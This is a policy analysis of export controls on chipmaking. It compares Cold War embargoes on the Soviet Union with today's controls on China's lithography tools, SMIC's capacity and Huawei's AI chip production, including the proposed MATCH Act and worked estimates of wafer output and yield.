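The two 1985 assessments disagree less than they seem to, since both put the Soviet Union roughly four to six years behind in chips. Pentagon officials were looking back over the previous decade when they described a microelectronics gap that had shrunk by half or more. The CIA assessment, titled "Little Prospect for Catching Up", forecast the next few years and covered whole computers, including disk drives, where the Soviets were especially weak.

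The Pentagon attributed most of the Soviet gain in chips to Western tools. By its count, the Soviet Union had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment since the early 1970s, some legally and many through front companies and false paperwork. In one year of the early 1970s, the illegal purchases included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 diffusion furnaces and 10 mask aligners, which position the pattern for each layer of a chip. Investigators had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in such diversions. The Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls, so it had reason to stress the damage. But if diverted tools did bring the Soviet Union several years closer to the West, an embargo that kept them out would have been valuable. That supports Bucy's choice of stage, though the diversions reflect badly on enforcement.

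Tools alone did not always help. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought an entire factory from Japan to make plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory that resists radiation. The Japanese firm handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976, the year it stopped making the product. Turnkey plants were the most effective form of transfer on Bucy's list, but this one made fewer than 8 million bits in its first 18 months, against a rated capacity of 120 million a year. The CIA traced the shortfall to poor Soviet metals.

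The National Academies' panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not closing the gap with the West in most technologies and might be falling further behind, partly because it depended on outdated Western equipment. The panel thought controls had slowed Soviet acquisition of Western technology and made it more expensive. Soviet documents that French intelligence obtained in 1981 show that the Soviet Union set aside the equivalent of well over $1 billion in 1980 to collect Western hardware and documents.

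The panel found that most of the benefit came from controls on a fairly narrow range of goods, including very fast computers, precise test instruments and equipment for making dense chips. Losing a few finished items to the Soviets generally did little harm, but even a few keystone machines could help them make many other things.

Dollar estimates also exist, but they deserve less trust. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported Defense Department studies that the panel had cited. The studies estimated that without controls, the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year, and the United States would have to spend $7.3–14.6 billion more to match the resulting advances. The department was defending its own policy, and the estimates depend heavily on what the Soviets would have done with the technology. The panel said that intelligence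 agencies could rarely be sure that Western technology had made a substantial difference to a Soviet weapon.

### Did the embargo cause the lag?

The CIA's 1985 assessment lists nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, and export controls are not among them. Central planners could not adapt when a design changed, so new machines often lacked components. Factories put output quotas ahead of quality. Managers gained little by taking risks, and design institutes produced plans that factories could not build. Secrecy led separate teams to repeat each other's work.

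Civilian industries that faced fewer restrictions offer a check on this explanation. Fiat helped the Soviet Union build a huge car plant at Tolyatti, with about $550 million of Western equipment and 2,500 Western technicians. The Soviets then renewed the agreement twice, which OTA took as a sign that they had not improved much on what they had received. They also bought dozens of complete chemical plants, but they still lagged in both industries. Imports may even have prolonged the lag. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* argues that engineers who studied a Western machine without having designed one themselves were often unable to develop the technology further.

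Central planning can't be the whole explanation, though. The same system put its first stored-program computer into operation in 1951, less than a year after the American equivalent and when CoCom's list was near its longest. It also produced some weapons as modern as any the West had fielded. OTA believed that the Soviet military could have closed the computer gap in the early 1960s by committing enough resources, but apparently chose not to. After the early machines, computers became a mass-produced business product that improved through competition and customer complaints, and central planning handled both badly.

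Export controls helped keep the Soviet Union from compensating for this by buying Western plants. OTA knew of only one Soviet purchase of a Western plant for making computer equipment, a Japanese memory factory that was probably the one at Yerevan. It attributed the lack of other purchases to both export controls and computer makers' reluctance to create competitors. Although the CIA emphasized planning, it thought that another turnkey plant or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while.

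On this evidence, central planning is probably most of the reason the lag persisted. The embargo made catching up slower and more expensive in a few technologies, most clearly in manufacturing equipment. Nobody has a good way to tell how many years of the lag each one caused, because the embargo's effects lasted longer in an economy that was bad at replacing imports.

### The precedent and China

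China has faced export controls before. During the Korean War the allies set up a separate committee, ChinCom, whose restrictions on China were for a time stricter than those on the Soviet Union. The allies abolished the difference in 1957.

Bucy's reasoning about keystone equipment still applies. A Chinese fab can have hundreds of machines and still be unable to make a better chip because it lacks one kind, and a handful of firms in allied countries make most of the machines that could be the missing kind. The old objections to end-use promises also hold, since a logic fab that makes phone chips can make AI chips too.

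Cold War controls put much less trade at stake than controls on China do now. Exports to the Soviet bloc made up less than 1% of American exports in 1985, and OTA used an estimate that all Western computer sales to the Soviet Union from 1972 to 1977 totaled about $150 million. The National Academies' panel was more worried about controls disrupting trade among the allies, which was far larger. China, by contrast, has in recent years been the largest market for fab tools. An embargo now requires toolmakers to give up revenue that pays for their research, and their governments to accept the loss. Controls faced commercial pressure even when less was at stake. Multinational Monitor (1987) quoted Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, blaming "commercial greed" for threatening six years of work on controls.

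China's trade ties have also given it much of what Bucy wanted to withhold. For decades, foreign companies have run fabs in China, trained engineers there and serviced their machines on site. These are the active, personal contacts that his task force ranked as the most effective ways to transfer technology. China can also retaliate through its hold on gallium.

No body like CoCom oversees today's controls. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands each license their own exports, so when they disagree over tools, none of them can veto another's sale. Any CoCom member could stop a shipment of embargoed goods by blocking an exception. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, leaves each licence to the exporting state, but any member can block a new control.

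China's chip firms compete for customers and can go bankrupt, even though the state subsidises and steers them. If central planning was the main reason Soviet computing lagged, the Soviet record gives little reason to expect a lag of five to ten years to last in China. An embargo of the same strength would probably delay China less than it delayed the Soviet Union.

The number of chips that AI requires helps the allies, however. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects, because those projects needed few of them. A few hidden machines could meet a weapons laboratory's needs in 1985. Training and running large AI models takes hundreds of thousands of chips, so a country that wants to compete in AI must either run whole production lines with good yields or smuggle chips on a very large scale.

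## Lithography machines and other fab tools

Fab tools are the closest thing in today's supply chain to the keystone equipment that Bucy's task force wanted to withhold. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House and State Department official, calls controls on them "the single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China. The record since 2019 only partly supports that claim, because the allies have kept the newest machines out of China but sold it enough older ones to support a large industry.

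### Why so few firms make lithography machines

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate and focuses the image onto a wafer. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure follows from the wavelength of the light, λ, and the numerical aperture, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus:

$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

Half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can reduce to a minimum of 0.25. A DUV immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres (nm) and a layer of purified water between lens and wafer that raises NA to 1.35, so its smallest half-pitch is about 36 nm. Most EUV machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, for a limit of about 10 nm.

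EUV light is very hard to make and steer. A laser produces it by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to use mirrors instead of the lenses in older machines. McGuire says that if one of these mirrors were the size of the Earth, its largest imperfection would be less than two centimetres tall. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts.

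ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines. It also ships 90% of the world's immersion machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Japanese firms make the rest, so the Dutch and Japanese governments control nearly all the supply.

More firms make the other tools, but they too are mostly in allied countries. McGuire puts the five largest toolmakers' share of the whole market at 80–85%, while Akimitsu puts it at 70%. McGuire says allied firms supply the entire market for the most advanced etching and deposition tools. He also says ASML and Tokyo Electron both rely on parts that only American firms make. For example, ASML gets light sources from Cymer in California, which gives the US government some leverage over a Dutch machine.

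### How an older machine prints a 7 nm chip

"7 nm" is the name of a generation of chipmaking, and no part of the chip is that size. The lines are still too close together for an immersion machine to print in one exposure. With multi-patterning, a fab prints every second line, then prints the ones in between. In principle, two exposures reduce the 36 nm limit to 18 nm, and four reduce it to 9 nm.

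Each exposure has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometres, and each requires extra etching and deposition. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and about a dozen critical layers need two to four immersion exposures where an EUV machine needs one. If 12 layers need four exposures each, that adds 36 exposures, any of which can ruin a die. As a hypothetical example, if 99% of dies survived each extra exposure, 70% would survive all 36, and if 98% survived each one, 48% would survive them all.

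SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022 without any EUV machines. The next generation, 5 nm, is harder. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. The cost figure makes sense only per wafer. If TSMC's yield were 80%, a good die from SMIC would cost almost six times as much as one from TSMC (1.45 × 4). A state that wants its own AI chips might pay that, but it would also get a quarter as many good dies from each wafer. In November 2025, McGuire was unsure whether China could make 5 nm chips without EUV and advanced American etching and deposition tools, and expected very low yields if it did.

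### The controls, 2018 to 2024

The first American tool controls targeted individual companies. In 2018 the Trump administration put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker, on the Entity List, and the company nearly went out of business. The administration added SMIC in 2020. In 2019 it also persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending EUV machines to anyone in China, and that restriction has held. Only ASML makes the machines, only the Dutch government licenses their export, and moving one takes three Boeing 747s, so smuggling one would be hard.

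In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The October 2022 rule, which followed from this goal, barred American firms from shipping a set of tools needed for advanced chips to anyone in China, and from shipping any tool at all to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. It also restricted Americans from servicing machines at those fabs, and American companies stopped all maintenance there. "Advanced" covered logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, and DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less.

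The United States issued that rule alone, and Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell much of what American firms couldn't. In January 2023 the three governments reportedly agreed informally to restrict some lithography tools, but they have never published the details. Japan then put controls on a broad range of tools. The Netherlands began requiring licences for advanced immersion machines, but did not widen its controls until September 2024.

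In December 2024, BIS tried to close a loophole that let American and allied firms supply listed fabs through their overseas subsidiaries. It extended the foreign direct product rule to any foreign-made tool that contains American content or a single chip made with American equipment. Every modern tool contains such a chip, so toolmakers can hardly avoid the rule by redesigning their tools. BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. It also restricted software that could unlock settings useful for multi-patterning on older machines.

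McGuire thinks the extension worked, because American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs over the next three months. That is a short period, and the slowdown provides little evidence about Dutch and Japanese firms, which the rule exempted.

His testimony compares American and allied rules as they stood in late 2025:

| | American firms | Dutch and Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced tools, to any buyer in China | Barred | Barred |
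| Some older DUV machines, to unlisted buyers | None made in the US | Allowed |
| Ordinary tools, to advanced fabs | Barred | Mostly allowed |
| Servicing at advanced fabs | Barred | Mostly allowed |
| Components, to Chinese toolmakers | Barred for most toolmakers | Allowed, unless specially designed for a controlled tool |

### What China got through the gaps

China bought 15 to 20 immersion machines a year in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it bought about 90, or 70% of all those ASML shipped, and ASML's sales to China reached nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue. The buyers could see tighter rules coming, and the allies took almost two years to move from the American rule to the wider Dutch one.

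In late 2025 the Entity List still left out many affiliates of the companies on it. McGuire says Huawei's unlisted affiliates are often across the street from its listed fabs, and that GTX Semiconductor exists to get around the restrictions on its listed parent. CXMT was not on the list.

There is good evidence that the American rules, when they applied only to American firms, also shifted some sales to allied firms. McGuire cites a House committee's finding that from 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms couldn't sell to. Their total revenue from China grew by only 50%.

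Servicing may be the most important gap in the controls on machines already in China. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without this help, but with it may be able to continue 7 nm production for the foreseeable future. Nobody has tested whether China could keep the machines running without ASML's help. Chinese engineers have worked alongside ASML's for years, and a fab that expects a cut-off can stock up on spare parts and take some machines apart to repair others.

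Component sales cause a problem that develops more slowly. A Chinese toolmaker that can't yet make a good vacuum pump or power generator can buy one from Japan, which is one of the two largest suppliers along with the United States. This lets Chinese firms build tools sooner than they could without imported parts.

### How many chips could 90 machines make?

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the immersion machines China bought in 2024 could support "several million" 7 nm wafers. It gives the inputs but leaves out some steps of the calculation, most of which are easy to fill in.

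| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines China bought in 2024 | 129 × 70% | about 90 |
| Passes per machine per year | 275 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours | 2.4 million |
| Passes for all 90 | 90 × 2.4 million | about 217 million |
| Passes per wafer | 80 steps × 1.5 to 2 | 120–160 |
| Wafers per year | 217 million ÷ 120–160 | 1.4–1.8 million |

A pass is one trip of one wafer through the machine. The fourth row uses the institute's judgement that a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The result falls short of several million. It would reach 3 million only if each wafer needed no more than about 72 immersion passes. That is possible because fabs can print the coarser layers on cheaper DUV machines that don't use water.

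The third row is a ceiling, calculated as if every machine ran at its rated speed for all 8,760 hours of the year, with no repairs, test wafers or waiting for work, which no fab achieves. If real output is half the ceiling, which is a guess, the range drops to 700,000–900,000 wafers.

Even so, the institute's main point holds. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies. If each die is close to the maximum size, about 60 fit on a wafer, and a yield of only 20% would give 12 good dies per wafer. Huawei would then need about 133,000 wafers. At 160 passes per wafer, it would need 18 machines running at half their maximum throughput.

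The bigger weakness is that the estimate counts only lithography machines. Multi-patterning also takes many more etching and deposition steps, and a fab without enough tools for those steps would leave its lithography machines idle. The 90 machines also went to many buyers, including fabs that make older chips for cars and appliances, and not all of these buyers can make 7 nm chips. The estimate based on 90 machines is therefore an upper limit on what the lithography stage could support, and SMIC's actual wafer output is much lower.

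If 18 machines are even roughly enough, the supply of scanners doesn't currently limit Huawei's AI chip output. Stopping new sales would have little effect on that output for some years, since China could move machines from less important work. This weakens the case for a sales ban as a quick measure and makes servicing and the other tools more important, because they affect whether China can use the scanners it already has.

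### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close most of these gaps at once. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner, its main sponsor in the House, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would work as follows.

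Within 90 days, the Commerce and State Departments would list the "key chokepoint" tools and components. An item would qualify if neither China nor another country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume. Some items would go on the list regardless, including immersion lithography machines that Chinese firms can currently buy. The departments would also list Chinese facilities, which would include fabs that make advanced chips and every Chinese toolmaker.

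American diplomats would meanwhile ask the allies to stop selling chokepoint tools to anyone in China, stop selling anything relevant to the listed facilities, and require licences for servicing there. Servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and advice. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own could keep buying.

If an ally had not done this by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to that ally's tools. It could do so by removing the December 2024 exemption or by restricting the American parts inside the tools. It could lift these controls once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own. The law would expire after five years.

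The deadline was 150 days in the version of the bill that Baumgartner introduced, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. By 20 April the committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), set it at 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 days. The June text kept both. A Taiwanese news report from 5 December, 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, still gives 150 days.

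The difference matters because buyers would use the time to stockpile. At the 2024 rate of 90 machines a year, China could buy another 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300. It would probably try to buy faster. The June text lets the Commerce Secretary grant the extension only after reporting to Congress on steps to prevent stockpiling, but it does not freeze sales during the first 240 days.

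The MATCH Act was not law as of 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances MATCH Act* (2026). In mid-July Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item on his website, reported that Senate leaders would put it in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the Senate's defence bill. Democrats had just voted against opening debate on that bill, for reasons unrelated to chips. The House passed its own defence bill a week later by 216 votes to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). In December members of Congress were still trying to get the act into the final defence bill for fiscal year 2027, with a vote planned before the holiday recess.

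### The case for it and the objections

Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, says that without these tools "China can't make their own chips" and probably won't be able to for years. That is too strong, since the machines China already owns can make chips for a long time, but it is closer to the truth for new advanced production lines. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor in the Senate, argues more modestly that keeping advanced tools out of China is necessary to hold back its chip industry.

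McGuire testified before the bill existed, but he recommended most of what is in it. He argues that years of negotiation have failed to bring the allies' rules up to the American ones, and that a threat would work better. His model is the 2022 export control coalition against Russia, when Washington applied its rules to everyone and then exempted the countries that adopted equivalent ones. The precedent is imperfect because most allies already wanted to punish Russia, and no Dutch company was getting a third of its revenue there.

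McGuire would also go further than the bill and ban sending China any tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size all advanced fabs use. This would be simple to enforce because officials wouldn't have to judge what a tool can do or who will use it. The ban would also cover most fabs that make ordinary chips, which he sees as a benefit because he expects China to dominate that market otherwise. The American Enterprise Institute prefers thresholds based on measurable properties, such as aperture and how accurately a machine lines up successive exposures. The institute would use the foreign direct product rule only if diplomacy failed.

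The Dutch government rejects the MATCH Act mainly on grounds of jurisdiction. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in playing up a quarrel between allies, but the Taiwanese report describes the same dispute, and both quote the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that allies have to agree on controls and that one ally can't impose them on the others. A senior European official told reporters that the White House, when asked about the bill, said only that it was Congress's initiative.

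According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. China now accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML might recover part of the loss by finding other buyers for some of the capacity it now uses for China, since TSMC said in October that the supply of fab tools was tight. But a customer who needs EUV machines won't take immersion machines instead.

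ASML also argues that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report citing the trade publication Digitimes. The argument is self-interested but plausible, since a ban would hand ASML's customers to Chinese toolmakers. The effect depends on how far behind those toolmakers are.

China could also retaliate. In April its State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. A Dutch firm might face Chinese countermeasures if it obeyed the MATCH Act and lose access to American parts if it didn't.

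### China's own tools

Most public evidence on Chinese toolmaking dates from 2023 to 2025, when the industry was growing quickly, so the figures below may well understate its current progress.

| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese toolmakers have 14% of their home market and 3.2% of the world's, more than double their 2020 share |
| December 2024 | ASML's chief executive says China is 10–15 years from matching its most advanced machines |
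| March 2025 | SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker, says its tools can help China make advanced chips |
| September 2025 | SMIC is testing the first Chinese-made immersion machine |
| October 2025 | A fab with only Chinese tools could probably make chips no better than 90 nm, a 2004 technology |

The last two rows describe different things, a machine on trial and a whole production line, so they don't conflict. SMIC is testing a machine designed for 28 nm chips and hopes to use it for 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm through multi-patterning, as it does with ASML's machines. A machine that works in a trial may still be too slow or unreliable for mass production. An all-Chinese fab would also need Chinese versions of every other tool, and the weakest one would limit what the fab could make.

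Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. This fits ASML's estimate reasonably well, though ASML was also warning that controls would speed China up. Both could be true if controls speed up China's development of immersion machines in the next few years but leave EUV a decade away.

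McGuire thinks the controls have widened the allied lead. China's best logic process was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind in 2025. TSMC's progress explains some of the widening, but China's stall at 7 nm is about what one would expect from a country with immersion machines and no EUV.

### A control that works slowly

A ban on tools only slows the growth of supply, unlike a ban on HBM or finished chips. Suppose China has 300 immersion machines, would buy 90 more a year without a ban, and would lose a fifth of its remaining machines each year without ASML's engineers. The starting number and the failure rate are invented, and the example leaves out Chinese-made machines.

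| Immersion machines in use | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further controls | 390 | 570 | 750 |
| Allies stop sales | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Allies stop sales and servicing | 240 | 154 | 98 |

The loss in the first year is modest either way. After five years, the sales ban alone leaves China with 60% fewer machines than it would otherwise have had, and the two measures together leave it with 87% fewer.

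Whether that means fewer AI chips depends on how many China is trying to make. Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies requires 18 machines, so even the 98 machines left in the last row could support more than five times that target. A target ten times as large would require 180 machines. The sales ban alone would never stop China from meeting it, but without servicing, the fleet would become too small in the third year unless SMIC's yields had improved by then. China could postpone the shortage by taking machines away from phone chips and ordinary memory, though this would hurt those industries somewhat.

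Tool controls also limit the supply of both logic chips and HBM. DRAM fabs use immersion lithography, etching and deposition much as logic fabs do, and HBM makers need additional etching tools for stacking. A shortage of tools would therefore slow both CXMT's memory production and SMIC's logic production, and it could keep limiting logic production after China had enough HBM of its own.

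## Logic chips made by TSMC and SMIC

A control on fabrication can work much faster than one on tools because it stops a Chinese designer from having its logic dies made abroad. A designer that TSMC turns away has few other manufacturers to choose from.

### How Huawei lost TSMC

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. BIS closed this gap in May 2020 with a foreign direct product rule written for Huawei (Federal Register, 2020). The rule requires a US licence for a foreign-made chip if Huawei developed the design and the fab's essential equipment derives from US technology or software. TSMC's fabs use such equipment, so TSMC could no longer make Huawei's designs without a licence.

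The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let fabs finish wafers they had started before 15 May, provided they shipped them by 14 September, so Huawei couldn't use those four months to place new orders. BIS amended the rule again in August with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). In October 2022 it applied the same approach to AI chips above a performance threshold for any customer in China. Chinese firms now have to make their advanced AI chips at home, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out.

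### The dies Huawei got anyway

In 2024 Huawei nonetheless obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through an intermediary, according to Epoch AI. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) count more than 2.9 million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the figure was more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TSMC stopped the shipments after discovering the diversion.

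The amount spent doesn't show which count is closer. If each wafer cost $10,000, which is an assumption, Huawei got 50,000 wafers. At about 80 dies of this size per wafer, that makes about 4 million dies, including defective ones. The yield would then be about 73% if 2.9 million dies were good, or 50% if 2 million were. TSMC could plausibly have achieved either yield.

Even the lower count is large compared with Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The 2025 total included 653,000 910Cs, which have two logic dies each. If all the other chips had one die, the two years' output contained just under 2 million dies. About 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, according to a CSIS figure cited by TrendForce. If that rate applied to all the chips, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million dies. On the higher count, TSMC's dies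 could therefore have supplied both years of production without any from SMIC.

Huawei used logic chips from both TSMC and SMIC. The American Enterprise Institute says that most of the Ascends shipped in 2025 used chips from Huawei's TSMC stock. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out within nine months, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will have used it up by the end of 2026.

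### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 by changing what a foundry, a fab that makes chips for other companies, has to establish about an order. Until then, BIS had advised foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance threshold. Customers could also misstate what a chip did, and their contracts could prevent the foundry from examining the design.

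Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer is based in Taiwan or certain other countries and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
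- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved gives the same attestation.

The first lists had 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, and 24 packaging companies. As BIS wrote the rule, designers that had not applied for approval could use the reporting route only until 13 April 2026. After that, a designer could use it for 180 days after applying. For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

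The foundry can check the transistor count without relying on the customer, because BIS defines it as the process's transistor density multiplied by the die's area. At an illustrative density of 100 million transistors per mm², a 137 mm² phone chip has about 14 billion transistors, well under the limit. An Ascend 910C die of about 665 mm² has more than 66 billion.

This is a sensible way to enforce a control because very few foundries can make such chips. BIS can therefore leave most of the work to them, including quarterly reports on what they sell to designers it hasn't yet approved. But the rule depends on the approved companies being honest. TrendForce reports a CSIS warning that some might be tempted to place orders for Huawei, and that Huawei could also try Samsung or Intel. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that TSMC was still making Huawei's server processors and network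 switches. If they were right, the rule had not completely cut Huawei off from TSMC, though the chips it was still getting were not AI accelerators.

Foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025, two weeks after the rule took effect. This was too late to block the dies Huawei already had in stock.

### How much SMIC can make

Once the stock is gone, Huawei depends on SMIC, and estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity vary widely. The newer figures come from two February 2026 articles, Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* and Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

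| Estimate by | What it covers | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS, early 2026 | China, 28/22 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, with a target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |

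The UBS figure includes older processes, which suggests that 7 nm capacity alone was well below 30,000–50,000. That fits Nikkei's figure better than SemiAnalysis's. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that some tools the company had bought might not form production lines in 2026 because it hadn't been able to get the equipment that goes with them. An estimate based on the tools SMIC owns could therefore be too high. His statement is also good evidence that controls on a few kinds of tool can delay a whole production line.

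Huawei's own fabs have not yet changed China's supply of logic chips much. Patel and colleagues cited reporting that the fabs' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026. But in February Tom's Hardware described Huawei-linked companies as still building pilot lines, and in August James (2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*) still called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

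The industry association SEMI put world capacity at 7 nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024, according to SMM's *SEMI*. SMIC's capacity would be about 5% of that by SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2025, and a little over 2% by Nikkei's.

### From wafers to chips

Turning wafers into chips takes a die size and a yield. The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately

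$$\text{dies per wafer} = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the area of the die. The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Epoch AI uses an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, which implies about 0.26 defects per cm². The table applies that defect rate to two Ascend models, assuming that Huawei gets 20,000 wafers a month and that 75% of packages work.

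| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies per chip | 2 of 665 mm² | 2 of 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Good dies per year | 3.4 million | 12 million |
| Finished chips per year | 1.3 million | 4.5 million |

The 950 is Huawei's main AI chip for 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei gave it smaller dies to improve yield as it moved production from TSMC to SMIC. The smaller die gives more than three times as many good dies per wafer, but each chip has 40% less logic area.

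Patel and colleagues say that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". "Per month" must be a slip for "per year", since 20,000 wafers with no defects would hold only 1.6 million of the larger dies. With that correction, their finding agrees with the table.

### Does logic still limit Huawei?

Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck for Ascend production by the end of 2025. They expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, which was more than Huawei had enough HBM for.

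That conclusion is less secure if SMIC has only the capacity Nikkei reports, because 20,000 wafers would then be its entire capacity. But Huawei probably needs fewer. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends (430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s). At the yields in the table, making them would take about 11,500 wafers a month, or fewer than 5,000 if all the 910Cs used leftover TSMC dies. Epoch AI's estimate is a demanding test of the conclusion because it assumes nearly twice as many dies as the 1.6 million in Huawei's reported target.

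So SMIC can probably supply Huawei on either estimate, but on the lower one it would have little left for anyone else. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than design ability. This could well be true of Huawei's smaller rivals even if Huawei itself is short of HBM. James reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. That shows strong overall demand for its wafers, but most are for older kinds of chip, so it is weak evidence about demand for 7 nm.

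Phone chips compete with AI chips for SMIC's 7 nm capacity. Xiaomi and Oppo can still have their phone chips made at TSMC, and Patel and colleagues argue that this lets Huawei make fewer phone chips and leave more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. If the allies ended that access, demand for SMIC's 7 nm capacity would rise, but AI chip output would fall only if wafers were the binding stage.

Half of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 are the version of the 950 that uses slower memory instead of HBM. An HBM shortage doesn't limit production of that version, so the more of them Huawei makes, the more likely it is that the supply of wafers from SMIC will limit its output.

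### Fewer transistors in the same area

SMIC's wafers also hold fewer transistors. Its best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation of chips, fits 224 million. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with N+3. SMIC had improved its transistor density, but the chip was still well behind foreign ones in efficiency.

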